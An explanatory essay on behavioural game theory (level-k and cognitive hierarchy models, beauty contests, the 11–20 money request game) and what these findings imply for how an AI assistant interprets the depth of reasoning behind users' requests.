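# How deeply should an AI assistant model the reasoning of the people it serves?

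## Reasoning about someone who is reasoning about you

An AI assistant infers what a person wants from what they say and do. To do this, it has to assume something about how the person chose their words, including whether they were thinking about how the assistant would read them. Behavioural game theory, the branch of economics that studies how people actually play games of strategy, has measured this kind of thinking since the 1990s. Its central quantity is depth of reasoning, the number of "I think that you think" steps a person takes before acting.

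Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, each type "order two bags of coffee" to an assistant that can see their last order, which in both cases was decaf. Ana wants decaf again and leaves out the word because she knows the assistant has her order history and will fill the gap. Ben never thinks about what the assistant knows. He bought decaf for a visiting aunt and now wants ordinary coffee. The messages are identical, but only Ana's omission means "same as last time." What the assistant should order therefore depends on how much it thinks the user is reasoning about it.

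Like Ana, people often give ambiguous instructions and expect their actions or goals to clear up the ambiguity, as Zhi-Xuan and Mansinghka (2024) observe in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) built a laboratory version of this problem in *When Contextual Inference Fails*. A builder stacks coloured blocks on instruction, but some instructions leave out the colour or the number. The natural guess is that the new stack matches the last one. A speaker named Pragmatic Pia omits these details only when that guess is right, while Literal Lisa also omits them when it is wrong.

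It is harder to say how many real users are like Ana. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) had the same human tutor teach 27 students twice, once labeled "human" and once labeled "AI". Some students reported writing more explicitly to the "AI" because they had different expectations of what it would understand, which means they were reasoning about their reader. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that people send shorter, blunter and less formal messages to language model assistants than to human agents, and attributed this to people seeing chatbots as less sensitive to nuance. That may be right, but people who aren't thinking about the reader at all also write short, blunt messages.

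### The guessing game

The best-known way to measure depth of reasoning is a guessing game, which economists also call the p-beauty contest. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) used it to study how far people reason. To choose well, a player needs some belief about the other players. The player then wants a best response to that belief, which is the action with the highest expected payoff if the belief is right.

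The level-k model ranks players by how many steps of this reasoning they take. A level-0 player does not reason about the others. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players, and so on. In a close variant, the cognitive hierarchy model, players respond to a mixture of all the levels below them. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives the people who classify players' remarks "My favorite number is 74" as an example of level 0. Under the same instructions, a player who wonders what the others will pick but doesn't best-respond to it still counts as level 0.

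If level-0 players spread their guesses evenly over the range, their average is 50. A level-1 player expects that and guesses two thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and so guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, at least in a group large enough that one person's number hardly moves the average. Heller (2026), in *Level-k thinking and cognitive hierarchy*, continues the sequence through 9.9, 6.6 and 4.4 to roughly 2 at level 8.

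The numbers fall towards the game's equilibrium, in which everyone says 0. In an equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to everyone else's. If everyone says 0, the target is 0 and nobody gains by changing their number. The same isn't true of any other number, because the target would be below it and everyone would want to go lower.

But 0 is usually a bad guess. *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* (Bühren and Frank, 2009) reports an average guess of 32.2 among its chess-playing volunteers, which made the target 21.5. Two of the three winners explained that they had expected most people to guess about 33.33 and had taken two thirds of that. This is level-2 reasoning, and it won because the average was close to the level-1 guess. A level-3 player would have guessed too low. The best strategy is to reason exactly one step further than the other players.

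So someone who reasons at a low level isn't necessarily a slow thinker. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), a survey of the field, suggests that people stop at low levels mainly because they expect others to, though it adds that the evidence isn't conclusive. It also points out that level-0 players need not exist. In experiments, most people reason at level 1 or 2, and perhaps some at level 3. Level 0 is mainly the naive picture of other people from which higher-level reasoning starts.

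Random choice is a poor starting assumption about how people send messages. The models of communication that Crawford and colleagues review start instead with a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes it. Ben is close to that sender. He is a literal user, someone who pursues a goal without adjusting his behaviour for the assistant watching him. Ana reasons at least one step further, because she considers how the assistant will interpret her words and chooses them accordingly.

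*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates successive levels of this reasoning with a game in which a speaker has to single out one of three coloured patches. Suppose two of the patches are purplish. A literal listener who hears "purple" picks between those two at random. A speaker who has thought about that listener says "blue" instead. A listener who has thought about that speaker can understand why someone would call a purplish patch "blue".

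In the guessing game, each level of reasoning has its own number, so a guess more or less reveals the player's level. In many other situations, different levels can produce the same behavior. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of two players claiming shares of a stock of items, where the best response to any claim is to take everything the other player left. If a level-0 player claims some bundle, a level-1 player claims the remainder, and a level-2 player claims the original bundle again, so someone who did two steps of reasoning behaves identically to someone who did none. Similarly, one message from Ana or Ben isn't enough to tell which is which.

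### Depth, planning and noise

Depth of reasoning about other people is different from planning depth, which is how many of their own future steps a person looks ahead, though the two are easy to confuse. A person alone in a maze has to plan ahead but has nobody to reason about. In board games the two are harder to separate, because looking ahead means predicting the other side's replies. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) models people who are new to a game as looking one step ahead. Its comparison model for experts, built on data from people with hours of practice, searches about five steps deep. Both figures measure how far ahead a player looks, not what the player thinks the opponent thinks.

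A strong chess player can plan brilliantly at the board and still reason only a step or so ahead when guessing what strangers will guess. The 28 grandmasters in Bühren and Frank's sample averaged 33.0, slightly further from the target than everyone else. *Chess Players Performance Beyond 64 Squares* (Bühren and Frank, 2012) reports that grandmasters resemble other people even when they play only against opponents of about their own strength. That makes it hard to argue that the grandmasters saw the answer 0 and sensibly assumed the rest of the field hadn't.

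Choices can also be noisy, as when a person knows which option is better but picks the other through haste or a slip of the thumb. Researchers usually represent this with the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a single parameter that controls how often, from completely random choice at zero to always choosing the best option at infinity. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, people choose it about 73% of the time when the parameter is 1, and about 95% when it is 3.

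People who reason through more steps don't necessarily make fewer errors. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) describes a level-k model with separate error probabilities for level-1 and level-2 players, so it can represent a careful player who takes one step of reasoning and a careless one who takes two.

Noise can't stand in for the other limits, even though one parameter is easier to fit than several. In a maze example from Jacob and colleagues, a walker heads for an orange star when the way there is easy to find, but for a blue star when the way to the orange one is harder to find, even though the best route is no longer than before. The noisy-rational model depends only on each option's true value, which hasn't changed, so it can't explain the switch. An observer who relies on it may conclude that the walker's tastes have changed. In simulated mazes,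 a model that estimated how far each walker could see correctly predicted 44% of next moves, against 20% for the noisy-rational model. The simulated walkers followed the better model's assumptions, so this is the best case for it.

When Jacob and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to data from people playing the colour game, the models predicted the speaker's target almost equally well (84.0% against 83.9%). But the depth estimates were more informative. The weakest pairs looked purely literal, while the stronger ones looked like a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who anticipate the listener. The noise estimates showed no such meaningful pattern.

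### Too much credit and too little

Parents have to teach children to look both ways before crossing a one-way street. Crawford and colleagues take this as a sign that children instinctively expect drivers to behave rationally, which drivers don't always do. They also mention the sign on the back of trucks warning that if you can't see the driver's mirrors, the driver can't see you. That sign is for people who forget to consider the other driver's point of view at all.

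An assistant can go wrong in the same two directions. If it credits people with too much reasoning, it mistakes accidents for signals or schemes. It treats Ben as if he were Ana, reads meaning into a word he merely forgot, and sends him decaf. A more suspicious assistant takes a clumsily worded request for a disguised attempt at something worse. If an assistant credits people with too little reasoning, it treats their signals and plans as accidents, so it sends Ana ordinary coffee. It also misreads a teaching user, a person who picks actions partly to show the assistant what they want. She corrects one date in a long document, expecting the assistant to see the pattern and fix the others, but it changes only that date.

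*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) describes more serious forms of both failures. An agent that always models others shallowly may miss malicious intent, and one that models them deeply during a cooperative task may come to believe they intend harm when they don't. The paper treats the choice of depth as a decision that comes before any inference about what the other person believes. If that is right, an assistant that starts from the wrong depth will still reach the wrong conclusion, even with better logic.

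People misjudge machines too. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three, first against other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against humans and 23 against the language models, and the share of students guessing 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Most of those who guessed 0 against the models explained that they expected the models to reason their way to 0. Both models had answered 50, though a guess of 0 still beats two guesses of 50 because the target is then 22.2. The models were early ones (GPT-3.5 and Claude 2), and practice may account for part of the drop, since everyone played the humans first. Still, at least some people adjust their behaviour to how they think an AI will reason.

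### Why an assistant is not an opponent

The guessing game has one winner, and a player who misreads the others loses alone. An assistant and its user mostly want the same thing. Their situation is closer to a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same payoff, like the colour game, where speaker and listener both win if the listener picks the right patch. Nobody gains there by staying a step ahead, and a user who wants to be understood has no reason to hide anything. Wagner and colleagues note that people and animals can get through cooperative tasks with very shallow models of each other, leaning on shared norms instead. The coffee problem would mostly vanish under a convention that an unqualified order repeats the last one, provided Ben knew about it. (The "mostly" matters: a user who is after something the assistant ought to refuse is a good deal more like an opponent.)

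An assistant also deals with the same user repeatedly. Level-k models describe how people respond to a game they haven't played before. With enough experience of similar games, people's behaviour tends to drift towards equilibrium, so the depths of reasoning found in one-off experiments may not apply to a user's hundredth request. Repeated requests also give the assistant evidence about the user. In the block-building task, Bila and colleagues give the builder 20 instructions from each speaker and reveal the intended structure after every one. The natural guess is wrong for 8 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. A builder who has seen a few of those has good reason to stop filling in her gaps but keep filling in Pia's.

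Unlike players of the guessing game, an assistant can ask questions. In one version of the block task, a correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and a question deducts 5. Asking and then building correctly nets 5 points, so asking scores better on average than guessing when the chance of guessing wrong is above one in four. With Pia that chance is zero, so asking halves the builder's score. With Lisa's incomplete instructions it is two in three, and guessing loses 3.3 points on average.

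## How many steps people take in experiments

Most people in experiments take between one and three steps of reasoning about the other players. Estimates of how many go further range from almost nobody to about a quarter. Experimenters see only a number on a card or a choice on a screen and have to infer the reasoning behind it, much as an assistant does with Ana's message. Economists invented several of the later games because they distrusted that inference in the earlier ones.

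### Guesses and payoff tables

Nagel had groups of 15 to 18 people play four rounds of the guessing game, with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) in each round. Some groups aimed at two thirds of the average, some at half of it and some at four thirds. In the first round, before anyone had seen the others' guesses, the average guess was 36.7 in the two-thirds groups and 27.1 in the half groups, and nobody in either set of groups guessed 0.

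Using several fractions was a good idea because level-1 and level-2 guesses depend on the fraction, unlike a person's favourite number. The level-1 and level-2 guesses are 33.3 and 22.2 when the fraction is two thirds, and 25 and 12.5 when it is a half. In both cases, almost half of the guesses fell close to one of the two numbers, and few fell between them. Only 6 to 10% were at level 3 or beyond. Many guesses remain unexplained, including the 10% in the two-thirds groups that were above 67, which is higher than the target can be.

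A single guess is weak evidence about any one person. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, used games in which each player picks one of three options and a table lists the earnings from every combination. They distinguished five kinds of limited reasoner by what a player assumes about others and how well the player finds the best option under that assumption. A further kind has accurate expectations. Jin (2016), in *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory*, reports that about 21% of their players looked like equilibrium players. People who take three or more steps make the same choices as equilibrium players in those games, so at most about a fifth of the players reasoned that far.

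In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) gave each person a series of guessing games against one opponent and looked for the decision rule that best fitted all of that person's guesses. They also recorded what information each person looked up. This is a useful check because someone who never looks at the other player's payoffs can't be working out what that player will do. Levels 1 and 2 were again much more common than level 3.

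### Asking for money

In guessing games, differences in confidence can look like differences in depth of reasoning, because a player who is fairly sure that the others are at level 1 should guess a different number from a player who is certain of it. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game that largely avoids this problem. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

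A player who isn't thinking about the other player would naturally ask for 20. A level-1 player expects that and asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and a level-3 player asks for 17. Asking for 18 is best for anyone who expects more than 52.5% of people to ask for 19, so a level-2 player doesn't need to be certain of what others will do. The bonus takes no money from the other player, so kindness is no reason to avoid trying for it.

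The players were economics students in Tel Aviv who hadn't studied game theory. Of the 108 who played the original version, 74% asked for 17, 18 or 19. Only 7% asked for 15 or 16, whereas in equilibrium players would choose at random with fixed probabilities, and half of all requests would be for those two numbers.

Perhaps the students stopped at 17 because each further step costs a shekel. To test this, Arad and Rubinstein had 53 students play a version in which a player who asks for any number below 20 receives 17 shekels, plus the bonus if that number is one below the other player's. Another 72 students played a version in which a player who asks for 20 also earns the bonus if the other player asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive.

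| Version | 20 (level 0) | 19 (level 1) | 18 (level 2) | 17 (level 3) | 11 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 12% | 30% | 32% | 20% |
| Same pay for every number below 20 | 15% | 40% | 21% | 9% | 16% |
| 20 can also earn the bonus | 13% | 47% | 22% | 10% | 7% |

People didn't take more steps when the extra steps were free. In both variants the most common request was 19, apparently because the rules drew attention to 20 and the students expected more people to choose it. Arad and Rubinstein conclude that people stop by level 3 because they don't believe that others take more than two steps. They suspect a link to everyday language, since most people can't follow a sentence about what A thinks B thinks A thinks once it has a few more layers.

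Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2017) found a similar spread in a labour-market game in which workers decide whether to pay to reveal how productive they are. Levels 2 and 3 were the most common. About 30% of players were at level 1 or below, and 25% were at level 4 or above.

That last figure may be too high. In the original 11–20 game, a fifth of the requests were between 11 and 16, which would correspond to levels 4 to 9. But when Arad and Rubinstein asked the students to explain their choices, many of these low requests turned out to be guesses. Only one student described 16 as the result of a fourth step.

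### Reasoning around a ring

In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) found more deep reasoners than most earlier studies had. In her ring games, which Jin describes in detail, four players each choose one of three actions. Each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, and player 4's depends on player 1's. Player 4 has an action that is best whatever player 1 does, so choosing it takes one step of reasoning. Player 3 has to work out what player 4 will do, which takes two steps. Player 1 has to follow the whole chain, which takes four.

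In Kneeland's experiment, each person played every position in two games that differed only in player 4's payoffs. Someone who takes two steps (level 2) reacts to the difference as player 4 or player 3, but makes the same choice in both games as player 2 or player 1. Kneeland could therefore measure depth by how far away a change had to be before a person ignored it. Of 80 people, 7% were at level 0, 22% at level 1, 27% at level 2, 22% at level 3 and 22% at level 4 or above.

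Jin suspected that the payoffs had made some people seem to reason more deeply than they did. In one of Kneeland's two games, the equilibrium action for players 1, 2 and 3 was also the one whose possible payoffs had the largest total, so a person who chose it just for its large payoffs could be mistaken for a deep reasoner. Jin removed this feature and still found more than 40% of people at level 3 or above.

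But in another set of games, where some of the equilibrium actions had the smallest total and could pay zero, the share fell to 10%. Of the 96 people who played those games, 17 tended to choose the equilibrium action unless it could pay zero, in which case they tended to choose the action with the largest total. These 17 could follow the chain of reasoning well enough, but their caution made it look as if they reasoned through fewer steps than they did.

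### Responding to a mixture

In the level-k model, a level-3 player oddly believes that everyone else is at level 2. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, give players a more sensible belief. Each player knows that other people vary in how many steps they take, and knows the proportions of those who take fewer steps, but wrongly believes that nobody else takes as many steps as they do.

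The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. The share of people who take k steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ (tau) is the average number of steps and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). Each level's share is τ/k times the share of the level below, so high levels soon become rare. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the limits of working memory, since a player at each level has to do all the calculations of the lower levels and then one more. In four of the five data sets they examined, this one number fitted almost as well as a separate estimate for every level up to 7.

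A level-k player believes that the share of people at a lower level h is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

and that the share at level k or above is zero. Dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to 1 again after the player has left out everyone at their own level and higher.

The typical estimate of τ is about 1.5. The median was 1.61 across 24 sets of guessing-game data and 1.55 across 60 estimates from other games, where the middle half fell between 0.98 and 2.21. Estimates for some groups and games are far from typical, and those in the guessing games ranged from 0 to almost 5.

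In the guessing game with two thirds and τ set to 1.5, level-1 players think that everyone else is at level 0, so they guess 33.3, as in the level-k model. Level-2 players think that everyone else is at level 0 or level 1. These levels make up 22.3% and 33.5% of the population, which becomes 40% and 60% when level-2 players ignore the rest. They expect an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guess two thirds of that, 26.7. Level-3 players expect 27.6% of people at level 0, 41.4% at level 1 and 31.0% at level 2, so they expect an average of 35.9 and guess 23.9.

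| Level | Share of people (τ = 1.5) | Cognitive hierarchy guess | Level-k guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 22.8 | 9.9 |

With more steps of reasoning, the level-k guesses approach 0, while the cognitive hierarchy guesses level off just above 22. The average guess in the cognitive hierarchy crowd is 33.5, which makes the target 22.3. The deepest reasoners there are almost exactly right because they leave hardly anyone out of their calculations. In the level-k model, deep reasoners are bad at predicting people because a level-4 player, say, thinks everyone else is at level 3, when very few people are.

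The number of steps we infer from a guess also depends on the model. A guess that rounds to 22 implies two steps in the level-k model, but five or more in the cognitive hierarchy model with τ at 1.5, where about 2% of the population takes that many.

People can also end up close to equilibrium without reasoning that far. Suppose a dozen firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. Level-2 players enter if they think lower-level players have left room and stay out otherwise, which helps bring the number of entrants closer to the market's capacity. In experiments, that number is surprisingly close to capacity on the first try, and Camerer and colleagues can reproduce this with a model in which players take only a few steps of reasoning.

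The model also clearly fails when the guessing game has only two players. The lower number then always wins, because two thirds of the average is closer to it than to the higher number. With τ at 1.5, the model therefore predicts that the 78% of people who take at least one step will say 0. In experiments, 0 is more common with two players than with three, but far fewer than 78% of people choose it. Many people seem to miss the best response altogether, which is a different error from taking too few steps.

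A much larger test casts some doubt on how well the cognitive hierarchy predicts choices in new games. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) drew 1,500 games at random from a huge set of variations on the 11–20 game and had 4,500 people play one each, mainly to test language-model simulations of people. On average, the simulations gave people's actual choices 1.48 times as much probability as the cognitive hierarchy did, and 1.38 times as much as equilibrium did. The smaller margin over equilibrium suggests that the cognitive hierarchy predicted no better than equilibrium here. But many of these games had an action that was best whatever the other player did, so the number of steps people take hardly matters in them.

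### One step ahead of the crowd

Suppose ten people play the guessing game with two thirds. Two guess 50, four guess 33, three guess 22 and one guesses 15. The average is 31.3 and the target is 20.9, so the three people who guessed 22 share the prize. Then a game theorist joins them, reasons to the equilibrium and guesses 0. The average drops to 28.5 and the target to 19.0. The people who guessed 22 still win, and the game theorist is further from the target than anyone except the two who guessed 50.

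The original ten took 1.3 steps on average, and the winners took two. Real crowds are similar. In Nagel's two-thirds groups, the best guess was about 25, not far from level 2, and about a quarter of the players guessed near that. Sometimes the crowd takes more steps. *Level K Thinking* (Dean, 2017) reports a class at Columbia University whose average guess was 23.5. That made the target 15.7, so the level-3 guess of 14.8 would have beaten the level-2 guess of 22.2.

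The 11–20 game also rewards reasoning only slightly further than the other players. Against the students who played the original version, asking for 20 shekels earns 20. Asking for 17 brings a 30% chance of the bonus and earns 23.0 on average, more than any other request. Asking for 16 earns an average of 22.4, and asking for 15 earns only 16.2. In the version where 20 can earn the bonus, almost half of the students asked for 19, so the best request was 18, which earned 27.4 on average.

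Someone who only wants to predict a crowd doesn't need the extra step and should assume the depth that people actually have.

### Where the counting starts

All of these levels depend on what level-0 players do, which experimenters usually have to assume. The same guess can therefore imply different depths of reasoning. In the guessing game where the target is half the average, a guess of 25 is one step from a starting point of 50. But a player might instead start by supposing that everyone says 100, and would then reach 50 after one step and 25 after two.

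When the target is two thirds of the average guess, the starting points lead to different numbers. Starting from 100, the guesses would be 66.7, 44.4, 29.6 and 19.8, but Nagel found that people's guesses didn't cluster around these numbers. She concluded that 100 isn't a plausible starting point for most people.

Arad and Rubinstein chose their game partly because its starting point matters less. If level-0 players picked a number at random instead of asking for 20, a level-1 player would still do best by asking for 19. That request would earn 19 shekels plus a 10% chance of the bonus, or 21 on average, while asking for 20 would earn 20.

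The problem is much worse when the options have no natural order. In one hide-and-seek game, a hider puts a treasure in one of four boxes labelled A, B, A and A, and a seeker opens one box. In equilibrium both choose at random, but in experiments both favour the third box. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) explained this by assuming that the third box stands out least, so a naive seeker tends to overlook it. A level-1 hider therefore puts the treasure there, and a level-2 seeker looks there.

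In *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, Wolff measured which boxes stand out instead of assuming it. When 405 people had to click on a box, 38% chose the second box (B), 35% the third, 21% the first and 6% the last. Given these figures, a level-1 hider should choose the last box. When Wolff replaced the model's assumed starting point with measured ones, the model no longer explained how people played. It could explain hide-and-seek if he assumed that players pick the more eye-catching box when otherwise indifferent, but it still failed in a related game where players try to avoid making the same choice.

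Crawford and Iriberri's assumption also led them to place many people at levels 3 and 4. Arad and Rubinstein report that Penczynski (2011) examined the arguments players gave in this game and found that they had no common starting point, and that only a few took more than two steps from their own starting point. Dean objects more generally that the level-k model fits any pattern of choices unless researchers add further assumptions.

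The starting point is just as uncertain for messages to an assistant. If naive users spell everything out, a user who leaves out "decaf" has probably taken at least one step of reasoning. But if naive users type the first thing that comes to mind, leaving it out isn't evidence of any reasoning.

### Acting at level 2 and thinking at level 2

Even a level-0 choice can come from someone who has thought about the other player. Students who asked for 20 in the 11–20 game typically explained that they preferred the sure money because, if they asked for less, they were unlikely to meet someone who had asked for exactly one shekel more. Some users who write plainly to an assistant may also have considered being strategic and decided that it wasn't worth it.

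People who act at level 2 may be able to think further. They might stop because they expect others to take only one step, or because two steps are all they can manage. Both groups make the same choices, but only those who can think further can respond when they learn that an opponent reasons more deeply than they expected. Jin devised a way to tell the two groups apart in a chapter called "Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?"

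The method works by letting some players see what others have done. Take a ring of three players in which player 3 has an action that is always best, player 2's best action depends on player 3's, and player 1's depends on player 2's. If all three choose at once, player 1 needs three steps of reasoning and also has to trust player 2 to work out what player 3 will do. If player 2 instead chooses after seeing player 3's action, player 1 still needs three steps but much less faith in player 2, who only has to respond to that action. People who held back because they expected little of others should now choose well as player 1, while people who can manage only two steps should still fail.

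In the experiment, with rings of four, 50 people acted at level 2 when everyone chose at once. Of these, 21 went further when the order of moves made it worthwhile, 21 had apparently reached their limit, and 8 fitted neither description. Of the 39 people who acted at level 3, 20 went further and 15 had apparently reached their limit.

So low expectations and limited ability led to the same behaviour equally often. This is hard to reconcile with Arad and Rubinstein's conclusion that people stop because of what they believe about others. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's work seems to support that conclusion, because the people they trained to play against computers that followed a fixed rule could respond well even to a computer playing the equilibrium. But people who can apply a line of reasoning after training might not come up with it unprompted, so both findings could be right.

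### What people expect of each other

In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (2017), Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona asked people directly what they expected others to do. First, 40 people played 11 games modelled on the 11–20 game. In one of them, players choose a number from 1 to 14 and earn that many points. They earn another 100 for being exactly 3 below their opponent, or 35 for choosing the same number. Players at levels 0 to 4 choose 14, 11, 8, 5 and 2, and the numbers in between match no level. Across all the games, 70% of choices matched a level, most often level 1 (29%) and level 2 (20%).

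Another 81 people predicted these choices. For each game, they placed 20 boxes above the numbers to show how they thought a group of 20 players had chosen, and they earned more the better their boxes matched the real choices. Thirty-nine of them expected an unbroken run of levels starting from 0, so anyone who expected level-2 play also expected levels 0 and 1. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes this kind of belief. But six of the 39 expected only level 0, which fits the level-k model just as well.

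The proportions also roughly fit the cognitive hierarchy. For 16 of the 18 people who expected at least three different levels, a Poisson distribution described the boxes better than equal shares did. People also tended to build their predictions in order, placing each box on the same level as the last one or one level above it.

The other 42 people spread their boxes more widely. They were about as confident in their predictions as the rest, and Fragiadakis and colleagues think these people expected the players' choices to be partly random. If so, about half of the people in the study weren't thinking of others as reasoning at successive levels.

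People don't always act on their stated beliefs. In some experiments Jin reviews, most people chose the best response to the belief they had stated. But Bhatt and Camerer (2005) found that people did so in only 66% of choices, and Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) found that most choices reflected one step less reasoning than the stated beliefs. Camerer and colleagues note that people sometimes take more steps when they are also asked what they expect others to do. So if an assistant asks a user "What did you expect me to assume?", the answer may reflect more reasoning than the original message did.

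## What raises or lowers a person's depth

Suppose an assistant has worked out that Ana takes one step of reasoning when she orders coffee. If she took one step in everything she did, the assistant could use that one measurement to interpret all her later messages. In *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested whether people's levels are this stable by having 116 students at Ohio State University play ten games of two kinds.

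### Levels that don't carry over

Four of these were undercutting games, in which players choose whole numbers and a table shows the winnings. In one, the numbers run from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 by choosing one less than an opponent who chose 4 or lower, or by choosing 4 against an opponent who chose a higher number. A level-1 player therefore does best with 4, a level-2 player with 3 and a level-3 player with 2.

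The other six were guessing games of the kind Costa-Gomes and Crawford used, in which each player tries to guess a multiple of the other's guess. For example, one player guesses between 100 and 500 and aims for 0.7 times the other's guess, while the other guesses between 300 and 900 and aims for 1.3 times the first player's. A level-1 player in the first role expects the other to guess 600 on average, and so guesses 420. A level-2 player in that role expects a level-1 opponent, who would guess 390, and so guesses 273.

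In the undercutting games, 39% of the students played at the same level all four times, but only 6% did so all six times in the guessing games. The table shows how often a student's level in one setting predicted their level in another, and how often it would have if students drew their levels at random.

| Prediction | Correct | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|
| From one undercutting game to another | 57.6% | 26.3% |
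| From one guessing game to another | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| From the undercutting games to the guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

Even the ranking of students by level didn't carry over from the undercutting games to the guessing games. Slightly more pairs of students switched order (25.0%) than kept it (22.7%), and the rest tied in at least one kind of game.

Working out the best response to the other player may be only one of several ways people approach a game. Georganas and colleagues suspect that a table of payoffs encourages this kind of reasoning. Instructions may matter too. In their guessing games, only 14% of guesses exactly matched the choice predicted by one of the levels, compared with 49% in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment. People in that experiment received longer instructions and first had to pass a test on finding best responses, which users don't have to do before they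 write to an assistant.

Because so few guesses matched a level exactly, the researchers had to estimate which level each of the others was closest to, and some of the instability may come from those estimates. Cooper, Fatas and colleagues designed a test that relies less on estimation in *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*. They changed one player's payoffs at a time and looked at who reacted.

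In one game, two travellers each claim an amount between 110 and 200, in steps of ten. Both receive the lower claim, but the traveller who made it also gets a bonus, and the other pays a penalty of the same size. A level-1 player expects the other's claim to be random, so she claims less when her own bonus and penalty go up. A level-2 player undercuts a level-1 opponent by ten. Her own bonus doesn't affect her claim as long as it is more than ten, but her opponent's bonus does, because it affects what the opponent will claim.

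In each of the three kinds of game that allow this test, only about 20% of people reacted consistently as a level-1 or level-2 player would. Almost nobody stayed at the same level in all three. Cooper and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for mistakes in finding the best response, and it still classed 89% of people as switching between levels. About half of these people seemed to pick a new level for every game, and the rest a new level for each kind of game. Confusion is unlikely to explain the switching, since the same people rarely made plainly bad choices in an auction game at the end of the session, when they were probably most tired.

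Cooper and colleagues conclude that a person's depth varies at random, as many other choices do. Someone who usually drinks tea sometimes has coffee, even though her tastes haven't changed.

Groups reason more consistently across tasks than the individuals in them do. When Cooper and colleagues fitted their model to four kinds of game, it predicted the overall pattern of choices in the fifth well. An assistant can therefore make a decent first guess at how deeply Ana will reason about a task from how deeply people generally reason about it. Knowing how deeply she reasoned about something else last week may improve that guess very little.

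### The cost of another step

Some of the variation does follow a pattern. People in Cooper and colleagues' experiment tended to use higher levels when doing so paid more. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, explain this kind of behaviour with a model of costs and benefits. Each further round of reasoning takes effort, and how much depends on the person and on how hard the game is to think about. Each round also has a value, which depends on what is at stake. People go on as long as the next round is worth the effort. If c(k) is the cost of the kth round and v(k) is its value, they stop at the smallest k for which

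c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1)

Suppose each round of reasoning is worth 20 units of effort to someone. The first four rounds would take 5, 10, 25 and 40 units, and each later round only 8, because by then they would have noticed that the same step keeps repeating. They stop after two rounds because the third takes more effort than it is worth. If higher stakes make each round worth 30, they do three. If each is worth 45, they finish the fourth round, see the pattern and follow it to the end. Before then, they can't take the easier later rounds into account because they don't know about them.

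Nobody does this sum in their head, of course. Alaoui and Penta claim only that people behave as if they did.

A person's capacity is how far they can see into that game at those stakes, and it limits the level they act on. Within that limit, they act one level above the number of steps they expect the other player to take. Someone who can take three steps but expects the other player to take only one should act at level 2. If they think the other player could take five, they act at level 3, because they can work through at most two of the other player's steps.

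So the assistant can't infer much about Ben's ability from his plain messages. He may find it hard to imagine how the assistant will read them, but he may also not care enough about coffee to bother, or assume that a machine would miss anything subtle. In either of the last two cases, he might write quite differently about his mortgage, or to an assistant he thought more of.

### Bigger prizes and busier minds

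Alaoui and Penta tested their account on 120 students in Barcelona with a version of the 11–20 game. The bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player was sometimes 20 tokens (€1) and sometimes 80 (€4). Players who asked for the same number each got 10 extra tokens, so that the chain of reasoning ended at 11 instead of looping back to 20.

In half of the sessions, the students also knew whether their opponent studied maths and sciences or the humanities. In the other half, everyone first took a test of strategic puzzles, and each student knew whether their opponent had scored high or low.

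| Student's own group | Opponent's group | Average request, bonus of 20 | Average request, bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences or high score | Same | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Sciences or high score | Other | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| Humanities or low score | Same | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Humanities or low score | Other | 16.8 | 15.6 |

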